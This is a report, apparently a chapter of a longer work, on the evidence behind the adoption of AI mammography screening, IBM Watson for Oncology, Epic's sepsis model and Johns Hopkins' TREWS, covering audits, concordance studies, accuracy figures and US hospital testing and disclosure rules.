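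The German sites did study their use of AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covered 463,094 women and reported 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 without, with no increase in recalls. The results did not include interval cancers. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not correct for. Still, the results came from real patients, and American clinics had no such evidence for CAD in 2001.

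Neither country needed a special fee to get started. The German paper gives a shortage of radiologists and a growing workload as reasons for interest in AI. Software that removes the second reading also saves a health service money directly, which can encourage early purchase just as a fee can.

England has been more cautious with AI for mammograms than with AI for chest imaging, which its health service had already bought. In November 2026, ten months after the Swedish results, it launched a £10 million trial of AI in breast screening that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

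## IBM Watson in cancer care: from a quiz show to hospital contracts

Makers of mammography software had to show the FDA some evidence from real mammograms before they could sell it, but IBM could sell cancer treatment advice to hospitals in the United States or South Korea without running a clinical trial. The best-known evidence for its system, Watson, was a win on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Two cancer products carried the Watson name. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston paid for its own product, which never went into clinical use. IBM sold the other, Watson for Oncology, to hospitals on five continents.

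### A quiz with one right answer

In February 2011 Watson played Jeopardy! against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful contestants, according to Science-Based Medicine. Watson won with $77,147, and Jennings came second with $24,000.

*Jeopardy!* clues are in ordinary English, often with puns, and contestants have to buzz in before their rivals. Watson searched about 200 million pages of stored text and listed many possible answers. More than a hundred programs then scored the evidence for each answer, for instance by checking whether the dates fitted. A statistical model trained on old clues combined these scores into a single confidence level, and Watson buzzed in only if it was high enough.

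Watson's quiz show win in 2011 was a real advance, and the match was a test as well as a display, because IBM could have lost. But it was weak evidence about cancer treatment. A quiz clue has one correct answer, which somebody has already written down, and Watson could stay silent when it was unsure. An oncologist often has several defensible treatments to choose from and may not learn for years whether the choice was right.

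Mistakes on the show also did little harm. One clue called for a US city with one airport named after a World War II hero and another after a World War II battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson said Toronto. It had bet only $947 and won the match easily.

### What the regents read

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. The hospital wanted an "Oncology Expert Advisor" that would read patients' records and the medical literature, suggest treatments and match patients with clinical trials. Lynda Chin, who led the project, chaired the genomic medicine department and was married to the hospital's president, Ronald DePinho.

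The hospital belongs to the University of Texas, whose governing board, the regents, had to approve large contracts. The University of Texas System's *Consent Agenda* (2013) asked them to raise the cap on IBM's contract to $16.4 million and add five more types of leukaemia to the pilot. If the system went into routine use, the hospital would pay IBM about a third of the value it got from Watson, and at least $450,000 a month, unless it chose to run the system itself. The item describes what the hospital hoped to learn from its patient data but includes no results from the first eight months of work.

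A year later the regents considered another $15 million, this time from donations, to try the system with doctors outside MD Anderson. The University of Texas System's *Health Affairs Committee* (2014) papers reported that live testing had begun in October 2013 and that "the initial results are positive", but gave no figures. The main open question in the papers was whether community doctors would be willing to use the tool, and they did not discuss how often it might give bad advice.

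The project's stated purpose was to bring MD Anderson's expertise to patients treated elsewhere, who often wait years for new discoveries to reach them. Neither item mentions the quiz show. The Texas Tribune (2013) introduced Watson by its *Jeopardy!* record when it covered the public launch, so the win helped with publicity, but whether it influenced the regents is a guess.

### $62.1 million

By September 2016 MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million on outside firms. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* notes that this leaves out staff time and the hospital's own computing. About $39 million went to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consultancy PwC, according to Ars Technica. The university's auditors published a review of the spending in February 2017. Accounts in Ars Technica and CIO give their main findings:

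- Six procurements, worth $51.4 million in total, had no competitive bidding, and two of them lacked the required justification.
- The hospital extended the IBM contract 12 times.
- Chin kept the project out of the IT department's approval process on the grounds that it was research.
- The hospital paid invoices whether or not the contractor had delivered the work, and set some fees just below the level that needed the regents' approval.
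- It spent donations that had not yet arrived, which left the project $11.59 million in deficit.

Chin replied that the IT leaders had never asked her to follow their policies and so had tacitly agreed. William McRaven, the university system's chancellor, accepted the finding about payments but argued that research goals shift, which often made the original contracts moot. He added that the records were too incomplete to show whether contractors had met the revised goals. Although a research project can reasonably change direction, the incomplete records meant that the hospital could not show what it had got for much of its money.

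CIO reported that almost all the spending went ahead without the regents' approval. That is hard to reconcile with the two agendas, which listed contracts worth up to $31.4 million for the regents to consider.

The auditors looked only at contracts and compliance. They said they were giving no opinion on the science or on what the system could do, which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. The audit is therefore poor evidence that Watson failed medically, though people often cite it as such.

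The state audit is equally poor evidence that Watson worked. In its response, printed in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, IBM said the state had found that Watson "achieved 90% accuracy" in lung cancer. But the auditors had only reported that the hospital's oncology staff told them about a figure near 90% from an internal pilot. Becker's Hospital Review, citing IBM, described the 90% as agreement with experts.

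Some doctors at the hospital liked the system. One leukaemia specialist told the *Washington Post* in 2015 that Watson's ability to summarise a patient's history was "amazing".

The project stalled for more mundane reasons. Chin's team had built its pilots on ClinicStation, MD Anderson's old patient record system. In 2016 the hospital replaced ClinicStation with the commercial system Epic, and nobody updated the advisor to read the new records. The switch was foreseeable, since the item directly before IBM's on the 2013 agenda shows that the hospital was already looking for a commercial replacement.

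*More Trainwreck Thoughts* (Dinsmore) reports that Chin also told the auditors that lack of interest and slow security reviews had kept any outside hospital from trying the advisor. IBM ended its support on 1 September 2016. By then the contract barred anyone from using the system to treat patients, except for testing. According to *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017), IBM maintained that the project was a success and "likely could have been deployed". MD Anderson said it had put the project on hold and would invite competitive bids.

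### Trained by one hospital

Watson for Oncology grew out of a partnership with another cancer hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. In September 2017 the medical news site STAT published an investigation of it, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

The reporters watched three Sloan Kettering oncologists and five IBM engineers train the software on bladder cancer. For each type of patient, the doctors decided which treatments it should show in green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended). They got stuck on patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, because there was little evidence for any option, but they still had to choose colours. In later sessions they would add real cases from their own hospital to reinforce the training.

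The software attached relevant articles to its advice, but the advice came from the preferences of Sloan Kettering's doctors, and its training did not include whether patients lived or died. Because it packaged specialists' judgement, it was closer to MYCIN than to the machine that won *Jeopardy!*. The quiz had shown that Watson could find answers in a mass of text, while hospitals were buying a system that reproduced doctors' treatment preferences.

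Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended the approach by calling Sloan Kettering's experience the next best thing to randomised trials, since its doctors have treated thousands of patients, including many with rare cancers. But some buyers did not know where the advice came from. A surgeon at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that Watson's advice was "a worldwide consultation". The head of a New Jersey hospital group believed that the database held the most effective treatments from around the world.

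### Who bought it, and why

By September 2017 more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, but only two were in the United States. IBM had found more customers in India and Southeast Asia, and hospitals in South Korea, Taiwan and Mongolia also used it. The product cost between $200 and $1,000 per patient. In mid-2018 IBM put the total at 230 hospitals and 84,000 patients, according to Healthcare Dive, though this count may include hospitals that used only IBM's genomics software.

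Hospitals gave various reasons for using Watson. At Manipal Hospitals in India, a board of 20 doctors met to discuss difficult cancers but had time for only one case in six. Watson could produce advice on the rest in seconds. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time.

At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat with five doctors in a "Watson center" with the software's advice on a large screen. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, said this made it easier for junior doctors to challenge senior ones, and that patients went home with a packet of information to study. Lee also argued that AI would reach every field of medicine, so "why don't we just start early?" The same argument would apply equally well to a bad product, and it resembles the conformity that researchers found among hospitals adopting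 quality management.

A doctor at Jupiter was blunter in comments that IBM recorded in internal documents, saying, "We bought it for marketing". The doctor added that the hospital had hoped IBM would achieve its vision but couldn't use the product for most cases. One angry doctor may not speak for the whole hospital. But hospitals seldom tell reporters that they bought a medical tool to attract patients, so a private complaint to the vendor is probably better evidence of that motive than a public interview.

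### Agreement with the experts

STAT found no independent study of whether Watson for Oncology helped patients. Most of the public research measured only concordance, or how often Watson's recommendations matched those of the hospital's own doctors. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects several results. The Shanghai figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, and STAT reported the Danish figure.

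| Where | Agreement with local doctors |
|---|---|
| India | Lung 96.4%, breast 93%, rectal 92.7%, colon 81% |
| Thailand | Lung 91%, colorectal 89%, stomach 78%, breast 76% |
| China | Lung 96.9%, breast 79% |
| Shanghai, 250 patients | Colorectal 91%, but 72% for stage II rectal cancer |
| Denmark | About 33% |

In *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and found overall agreement of about 82%. They counted a match if the doctors' treatment was green or orange on Watson's list. Counting orange treatments can raise the agreement rate substantially. In *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019) studied 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at Gil Medical Center. The doctors' choice was green for 41.5% of the patients, and green or orange for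 87.7%.

Disagreement did not always mean Watson was wrong. In China, the main cause was money. In South Korea, national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Danish oncologists thought Watson gave too much weight to American studies. Other disagreements are harder to excuse. A surgeon in Busan said that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for breast cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that it cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

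Concordance counts all these disagreements equally. Suppose three tools each advise on 1,000 patients, and we know how every treatment would turn out.

| Tool's advice, compared with the experts' | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same treatment | 900 | 900 | 700 |
| Different, equally good | 100 | 80 | 200 |
| Different, better | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Different, dangerous | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Concordance | 90% | 90% | 70% |

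Tools A and B have the same score, but B's advice would endanger 20 patients. Tool C would do the most good despite having the worst score. A tool with 100% concordance could save an expert time but could not improve the treatment, because it would never change what the expert did.

High concordance is more useful to a hospital like UB Songdo. A general doctor with no cancer training would probably do much better by following advice that matches an oncologist's in nine cases out of ten, but is also the least able to recognize the one in ten that doesn't match. At Jupiter, by contrast, oncologists could see that Watson's suggestion for a 73-year-old with lung cancer was the chemotherapy they had already picked.

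In a better-designed later study, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), a panel of oncologists at Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok judged pairs of treatments without knowing which came from Watson. The method was much like the blinded test of MYCIN four decades earlier. The co-authors included MYCIN's developer, Edward Shortliffe, and several IBM employees. The panel found Watson's option identical to the doctors' treatment or an acceptable alternative to it in about 70% of 313 cases. "Acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's usual practice, so this study, too, did not measure what happened to patients.

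*Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of cancer advice systems, lists concordance, the measure IBM relied on, for several other products. Concordance is cheap and quick to measure because researchers can run old cases through the software without waiting years to see who survives. IBM also had a commercial reason to avoid a trial. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who wrote a book on medical AI, pointed out that hospitals were already buying Watson, so a good result would bring little extra business and a poor one would hurt the whole company.

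### Advice for a bleeding patient

IBM had some safety evidence of its own. In June and July 2017, Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of its Watson Health division, showed colleagues slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". STAT obtained the slides and reported on them in July 2018.

In one example, summarised by Gizmodo, Watson suggested chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although bevacizumab's label warns that it can cause fatal bleeding. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the slides attributed the problem to how IBM and Sloan Kettering had trained the software. They had used a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data, and a few specialists' opinions instead of treatment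 guidelines. IBM had told customers that the advice was based on data from real patients.

Sloan Kettering said the bleeding man was part of a test and that no real patient had received this advice. According to Fortune (2018), IBM called STAT's report "not an accurate or timely representation" of its product and pointed to improvements since then, including 11 software releases. There were no reports of harm to patients.

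The replies are partly persuasive. Companies test software in order to find errors like this one, and nobody can tell from a handful of examples whether the error rate was 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. But customers as well as IBM's own specialists had reported bad advice, and dozens of hospitals were already using the product. The lack of reported harm is also weak evidence of safety, because many cancer patients die whatever treatment they get, and nobody was comparing patients whose doctors used Watson with those whose doctors didn't.

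Norden left IBM in early August 2017. In STAT's first investigation, published a month later, he dismissed the idea that the company should have run a clinical trial, and asked whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. A parachute's benefit is obvious because almost everyone who jumps without one dies, whereas doctors in well-staffed hospitals often could not see that Watson made any difference to treatment. Norden also said that no such system was ready for use without expert oversight, which would have ruled out the way UB Songdo was using Watson.

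Hospitals that signed up between July 2017 and July 2018 had to decide without seeing the slides, which contained evidence of danger that only IBM had.

### Cost and poor fit

The clearest case of evidence changing a decision comes from Denmark. Before deciding whether to buy Watson, oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen compared its advice with their own, found that the two agreed in only about a third of cases, and dropped the project. This local evaluation worked as it should, even though agreement with doctors is a crude measure. The low agreement doesn't prove that Watson's advice was bad, but it does mean that Danish doctors would often have overruled it.

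Elsewhere the complaints were mostly about cost and usefulness. Hospitals that did not link Watson to their patient records had to type the data in, as doctors once had with MYCIN. At Jupiter a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week on this. Linking the systems was expensive, and the investment bank Jefferies reported in 2017 that consulting costs were putting potential clients off Watson. Updating Watson's advice was slow. Mark Kris, Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, said one conference presentation had changed the treatment of metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week, while Watson's trainers still had to add new papers and cases by hand.

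IBM kept selling Watson for Oncology after the slides became public, but had withdrawn it by 2021. In January 2022 the company agreed to sell much of its health data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. Poor fit and cost probably did more to end the product than the safety findings, since hospitals were complaining about both before they knew of the slides. The bad publicity in 2018 probably also hurt sales. The poor fit and the safety problems had a common source, because software trained on the preferences of a few New York specialists was likely to suit other hospitals badly and to make mistakes with patients its trainers had not considered.

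## The Epic sepsis model: adopted through the record system

Hospitals that wanted Watson for Oncology had to buy it and then either link it to their patient records or type the data in. Epic Systems sells *electronic health records* (EHRs), a hospital's main patient record software, to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. It supplied the Epic Sepsis Model free, and hospitals didn't have to link it to their records or type in data. Hundreds of hospitals had the model by June 2021, when researchers outside the company published what they described as the first independent test.

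Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many milder illnesses.

### A score every 15 minutes

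Epic released the first version in 2018. The company had built it from 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model is a logistic regression, which gives each fact about a patient (*x*) a weight (*b*), adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

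The facts include vital signs, laboratory results and some of the doctors' own decisions, such as giving antibiotics. The software repeats the calculation about every 15 minutes and shows the result as a score from 0 to 100. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours.

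Each hospital chooses the minimum score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. Taken literally, a score of 6 means a 6% chance of sepsis, so a hospital that alerts at that level should expect most of its alerts to be false.

### Free and already installed

Researchers had published many sepsis models before 2018, but few hospitals adopted them. Healthcare Innovation reported that record vendors supplied models instead, because they could put a warning into software that clinicians already had open. Epic's model also took its data straight from the record, which the Leeds program could not do.

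Hospitals had reasons to want a sepsis alarm, regardless of who made it. Federal agencies judge hospitals partly on how they handle sepsis, and international guidelines strongly recommend screening patients for it.

Some hospitals also had a financial reason to adopt the model. In July 2021 STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms and making other technical upgrades, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The payments came through an "honor roll" programme that Epic started in 2017. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary, and that a hospital needed some sepsis prediction model to qualify but could use another vendor's or its own. Still, a hospital would have had to buy or build the alternative, while Epic's model cost nothing. It is not known how many hospitals adopted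 the model because of the payments.

Hospitals had only modest evidence about the model. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the company had presented some results with researchers from other health systems. The model had no public success like Watson's on *Jeopardy!*. The Michigan researchers attributed its spread to easy integration and loose federal regulation. Hospitals' own reasons for adopting it are harder to document, probably because many never bought it separately and so produced no tender or scoring sheet.

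### What the Michigan researchers counted

Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the university's hospital. He noticed how little vendors disclosed about their tools, and he, Andrew Wong and other colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. They published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021, reporting an AUC of 0.63.

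Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The model missed 1,709 of these cases and caught 843. It also flagged 6,128 hospitalisations in which the patient did not develop sepsis, bringing the total flagged to 6,971.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

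- Sensitivity was 843 / 2,552, or 33%.
- Positive predictive value was 843 / 6,971, or 12%.
- Specificity was 29,775 / 35,903, or 83%.

Clinicians would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they had rechecked patients every time the score passed 6, they would have needed 109 checks to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

Although the model missed two-thirds of cases, doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients it missed. That leaves about 680 patients whom both the model and the doctors were slow to catch. The model flagged another 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time. An early warning might therefore have made a difference for roughly 870 patients, and the model flagged about one in five of them.

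### Credit for what doctors already knew

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, but hospitals bill differently, and a case that no doctor recognised is unlikely to appear on a bill. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to identify cases that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they intervened.

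Timing can inflate a model's measured performance even when researchers use a better definition of sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics and blood tests. Those orders cause the model's score to jump at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 5:00. The evaluation would credit the model with nearly three hours' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

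In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by calculating the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, each time leaving out more of the later scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign that a clinician had already recognised the problem.

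| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria, so the last row covers most of the situations in which a warning would be useful. Part of the fall may be because the record contains less information early in a stay, which would limit any model. Even so, a hospital that had seen only the first row would have expected much better performance.

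### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the 2021 study had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team trying to catch as many cases as possible. The company said that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher threshold, and that each hospital should tune the model before using it. But Michigan did use a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed more cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, because AUC does not depend on which threshold a hospital chooses.

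Epic's better argument was that the model was meant to find patients whom doctors would otherwise miss, and would probably have found these 183 in live use. Finding them is a real benefit if staff act on the alerts. But staff would have had to respond to 6,971 flagged hospitalisations, or 38 for each of these patients, without starting to ignore the alerts.

The company also denied that the model was secret. Its customers could see the full formula and the accuracy figures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The figures were still not public, and access to them did little to help a hospital with nobody qualified to check them.

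Finally, Epic told Becker's that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health in South Carolina and by 7% at Yale. Healthcare Innovation gave the Prisma figure as 4%, perhaps because one number is a relative change and the other a change in percentage points. A Prisma team later published a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began.

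Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that this result may be misleading, because staff who look harder for sepsis find milder cases. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff then diagnose 25 more patients who would have recovered anyway, the rate drops to 16%, although 20 patients still die.

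Better evidence for Epic's model came from MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to usual care or care in which the model's warnings also went to doctors and a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the group with these warnings and 3.0 hours in the usual-care group. The trial was too small to show whether the warnings reduced deaths. But it suggests that a fairly inaccurate model can help when someone is assigned to respond to its warnings, much as the Leeds program seems to have helped as part of a package.

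### More hospitals and a second version

Michigan was a demanding place to test the model. Researchers studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals and found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* quotes their suggestion that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less seriously ill patients. The number of alerts could also change even when the software stayed the same. At 24 hospitals, alerts rose sharply when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had fewer patients.

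Epic released a second version in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company began recommending that the model be trained on a hospital's own data before clinical use and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Both changes address the criticisms from Michigan. Those criticisms may not have prompted the new version, though, because Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* dates the start of development to February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out.

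The new version is a series of small decision trees trained on a few hundred thousand past encounters, with each tree correcting some of the errors of those before it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan's.

| Range across four health systems | Original | Revised |
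|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The revised model was better than the original at every site and on every measure. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. But at least three-quarters of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, and the right threshold differed widely between sites. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or raise many more false alarms.

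The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has had no blood count, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that window. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so 60% of the remaining cases is about 42% of the total.

Dutta and colleagues tested the revised model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, before deciding whether to use it. For five and a half months the software scored patients without showing the results to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis that Epic used for training, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two others. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Excluding scores recorded after doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures made little difference, but excluding those recorded after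 the first lactate test lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore still come from doctors' own suspicions of sepsis.

These figures mostly describe whether a patient's score ever reached the alert threshold during a stay. A nurse who sees an alert needs to know whether the patient is about to develop sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the model both ways for 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine. The AUC was 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Tufts had not trained the model on its own patients, which probably made its results worse. At Mass General Brigham, where the model was trained on local patients, the AUC for individual scores was 0.84.

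Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff. Silencing them lowered the AUC to 0.53 in the Tufts data, apparently because an early false alarm could silence a later true one.

The published evidence changed hospitals' behaviour slowly. Some turned the original alerts off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. But according to Epic's figures, reported by Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, compared with 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, on the new one. Michigan used the original to alert its staff until it switched in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published the AUC of 0.63. A hospital with no alternative ready may prefer a poor alarm to none, and training the new version on local data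 takes work that switching on the old one did not.

### TREWS: better evidence, fewer hospitals

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had meanwhile built a rival, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Suchi Saria, who led the work, founded Bayesian Health to sell it. In 2022 Roy Adams, Saria and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on five hospitals where TREWS had monitored about 590,000 patients.

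The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Nobody had published a prospective study of this size of how Epic's model affected deaths.

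The study was prospective but not randomised, and TREWS monitored every patient in it. It compared patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly by clinicians with patients whose alerts were not. A doctor might confirm quickly because the ward is quiet, or because the patient has a textbook case that is easier to treat. Patients with a confusing illness would tend to end up in the slower group and might die more often regardless of the software. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were, but only using what the records contained.

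The result therefore supports the view that responding promptly to an alert helps, but it does not show how many patients would have died in the same hospitals without TREWS. The trade press has been less careful, for example in HospiMedica International's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026).

In a companion study, Katharine Henry and colleagues reported that clinicians at the five hospitals evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Many sepsis alarms get far less response, so the way TREWS presented its warnings may have mattered as much as its accuracy.

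Bayesian Health applied to the FDA in March 2025 for clearance of its sepsis device and received it on 30 April 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Such clearance means the agency considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and does not require proof that it saves lives. According to Innolitics' *K250680 · Bayesian Health, Inc* (2026), clinicians may not use the device as the sole basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis, and the company has not validated it for some groups, including children and maternity patients.

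TREWS had better outcome evidence than Epic's model for four years and still reached far fewer hospitals. Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor* described the clearance as a step towards widespread adoption, which implies that adoption was not yet widespread. Hospitals that use Epic's record system already have its model, but they have to buy TREWS from a separate company and connect it to their records. Extra Medicare payments might narrow the gap. In May 2026, Bayesian Health was waiting to hear whether Medicare would pay hospitals extra for using TREWS from October, according to Medical Device Network.

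### Which hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% had models from their record vendor, as Epic's customers did. Among all hospitals using models, 61% had tested accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, which is when a model works worse for some groups of patients.

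Federal figures for 2024 look much better, with 82% testing for accuracy and 74% for bias. Most of the apparent improvement probably comes from a different way of counting. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey and separated hospitals that test all or most of their models from those that test only some.

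| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Nong and colleagues reported 61% and 44%, which are close to the "all or most" figures for the same year. Testing became more thorough between 2023 and 2024, but the share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed.

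Even the thorough figures may make hospitals' testing look better than it is. They come from one person at each hospital, typically the chief information officer, and about half of the hospitals did not reply. In 2024 another 15% said they did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. The survey also does not record how good the tests were, so a hospital that ran a silent trial for months, as Mass General Brigham did, could give the same answer as one that looked at a few dozen charts.

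Large hospitals, urban hospitals and those that belong to a chain are more likely to test their models than small, rural and independent hospitals, which also use fewer models. Nong and colleagues found that testing was also more likely at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that build their own models, which already employ people who know how to test them. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals had any models, compared with 86% of those in a chain. Use also differed by record vendor, with 90% of the market leader's customers using predictive AI, compared with 50% of other vendors' customers.

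Small hospitals would struggle to test a sepsis model even with the right staff. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had a combined 102 cases of sepsis in the five and a half months of its study, an average of 51 each. If a model caught 60% of 51 cases, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. The nine-hospital study gives some reason to hope that the original Epic model works better at small hospitals than it did at Michigan. These hospitals might benefit most from the model, but they are also the least able to test whether it works for them.

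Local testing has limits for large hospitals as well. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a children's health system where a vendor's model was less accurate than the vendor had reported. Still, after staff began using it, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths also fell, though the difference could have been due to chance. With an accuracy test alone, the hospitals might have rejected a tool that was probably doing some good.

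### A rule about disclosure

Federal regulators responded to the spread of vendors' models by requiring disclosure. The HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023, applies to companies whose record software is federally certified. They must give users 31 items of information about how they built, validated and maintain each predictive tool they supply, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the items, including the tool's intended use, unsuitable uses and a description of the training data. Vendors had until 31 December 2024 to comply.

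About a year later, the federal health IT office, ONC, proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove the requirement for these disclosures, which it calls AI "model cards", along with more than half of the other certification criteria. The office wants to reduce costs for software companies. It also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In a February letter to the office, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. In August 2026 the repeal was still a proposal, so the requirement remained in force.

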